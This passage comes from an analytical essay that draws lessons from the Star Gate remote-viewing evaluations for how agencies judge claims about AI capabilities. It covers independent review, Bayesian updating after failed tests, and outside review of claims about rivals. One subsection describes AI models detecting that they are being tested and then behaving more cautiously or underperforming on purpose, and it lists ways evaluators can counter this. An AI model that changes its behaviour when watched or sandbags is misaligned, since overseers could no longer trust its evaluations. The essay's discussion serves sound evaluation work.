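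Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that the companies and offices building AI weapons benefit from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory. An agency should therefore give claims about a rival's AI to reviewers whose budgets don't depend on their conclusions. The reviewers should keep evidence about the rival apart from guesses based on American results. The missile gap shows that independent review isn't enough if nobody has to answer the reviewers, so the agency should also have to respond to their objections in writing.

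But a government often can't wait for good evidence. Fear of a German bomb motivated many of the scientists behind the American atomic bomb, although Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942. The Bulletin calls the fear mistaken but says that the scientists were "surely right" to go ahead, given what they knew. The article's reassurance that the United States had a comfortable lead in AI research and talent now looks dated. By December 2026, one estimate put the best Chinese model with public weights only about three months behind the best public closed models.

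### Where the comparison fails

#### AI works every day

Anyone can ask an AI model to write a program and then run it. Remote viewing had no comparable everyday demonstration, so an evaluator should start with very different expectations in the two cases.

The calculation of whether Star Gate was worth funding assumed that a real capability would pass the test 80 percent of the time. One failure then lowered the chance that the capability was real from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,700. If the chance starts at one in two, which is reasonable for many claims about AI, the same failure lowers it only to about one in six. An agency could sensibly give up at one in 4,700 but run another test at one in six.

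Lindsay's article shows the risk of relying too much on the sellers' motives, since a company's wish to exaggerate is weak evidence of what its model can do. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027, or even 2041, at approximately zero, and he described language models as machines for producing plausible text with no concern for truth. Eleven months later OpenAI announced its computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory. The proof doesn't refute his forecast, which was about a single system that exceeds human abilities in every area, but his description of language models gave readers little reason to expect such a proof.

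Success in everyday use is also limited evidence. A model that writes excellent software may still be poor at judging whether a ship carries weapons, and a company may make claims about a secret model that nobody outside the company has used.

#### Reviews go out of date

The average effect in the remote viewing experiments was nearly the same at SAIC as it had been at SRI, so a review could take months or even years without becoming much less relevant. An AI review that takes six months may describe a model that its developer has already replaced twice.

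Negative findings about ability go out of date faster than positive ones. If a model can find a certain type of software flaw, its successor probably can too, and the successor might also find types that the earlier model couldn't. Findings about reliability and safety are less predictable, because an update can introduce new faults. Every verdict should therefore include the model, the date and the settings, and the agency should rerun the test after each important update. Small tests that a few people can repeat quickly suit this better than one large review like AIR's.

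#### Models may behave differently in a test

Star Gate's viewers said that the pressure of evaluation made their results worse, and nobody could check whether this was true. A similar problem is more serious with AI, because a model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a file with an obvious name, and then act more carefully than it would in real use or perform worse than it could.

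A failed test is then weaker evidence about what the model can do. Suppose a capable model now passes the test only 40 percent of the time instead of 80. Each failure multiplies the odds that the capability exists by 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, instead of 0.21. It takes more than three such failures to provide as much evidence as one did before.

Evaluators of AI have tools that AIR lacked. They can disguise a test as ordinary work, run the same model a thousand times, and compare its behaviour in tests with records of its normal use. They can also restart a model from the same state with one word of its instructions changed, which a reviewer could not have done with a human viewer.

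#### Missing a real capability

If remote viewing was real, the CIA gave up a source that its customers had hardly used. Wrongly dismissing an AI capability could do more harm, for example by leaving a country's computer networks open to attack.

Langan Riekhof and Lin collect cases in which governments underestimated a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had expected. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. Researchers could follow China's progress through papers, patents and commercial activity, but government officials rarely talked to them. Observers had also assumed that export controls on advanced chips would hold China back, overlooking that its engineers could write software to get more out of the chips they had.

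In this case, outside review would have corrected a false sense of safety, although it is meant to prevent false alarms about rivals. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend appointing an official "devil's advocate" to make leaders prepare for events they consider unlikely, and constantly monitoring research across many fields. Their paper also includes an example of a false alarm. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was continuing its programs for weapons of mass destruction, but after the invasion US forces found no evidence of them.

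An agency can reduce both errors by deciding separately whether to buy a system and whether to prepare for a rival's use of one. If preparing for a new kind of attack costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage, it is worth the money when the chance of the attack is above one in 100. Buying a tool that analysts will rely on every day should require much stronger evidence that it works. The agency could reasonably refuse to buy a system and still prepare for a rival to use a better one.

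Star Gate also illustrates a flaw in this reasoning, which is that almost any threat looks worth $10 million if the imagined damage is large enough. Spending that much on each of 200 threats would cost $2 billion. The agency still has to test the claims cheaply before spending that much on every threat, and it should prefer precautions that help against several threats at once, such as replacing old encryption.

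### Which rules hold for AI

All six rules apply to AI, but most need some change. The last column lists who recommends something similar for AI or for military technology that includes AI. "Inference" marks a rule that comes only from the comparison with Star Gate.

| Rule | How it holds for AI | Who makes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Use independent judges | Well, if the developer sets up the system beforehand | Lin |
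| Test existence and usefulness separately | Very well, because AI's usefulness is often the harder question | Partly Lin; the false-alarm example is inference |
| Write predictions down first | Well, if surprises lead to another test | Inference; Lin only on setting a period |
| Make users bear some cost | Weakly, and only after a free trial | Inference |
| Set a stopping rule | For single projects, with a condition for trying again | Lin; Ciocca and colleagues supply the objection |
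| Get outside review of claims about rivals | Well, if reviewers also look for threats that officials have missed | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists; Langan Riekhof and Lin |

An agency with time for only one of these should test usefulness under working conditions. Such a test could have shown whether Star Gate was useful as an intelligence service without anyone deciding whether psychic powers exist. It would also reveal the 495 false alarms before analysts had to check them.
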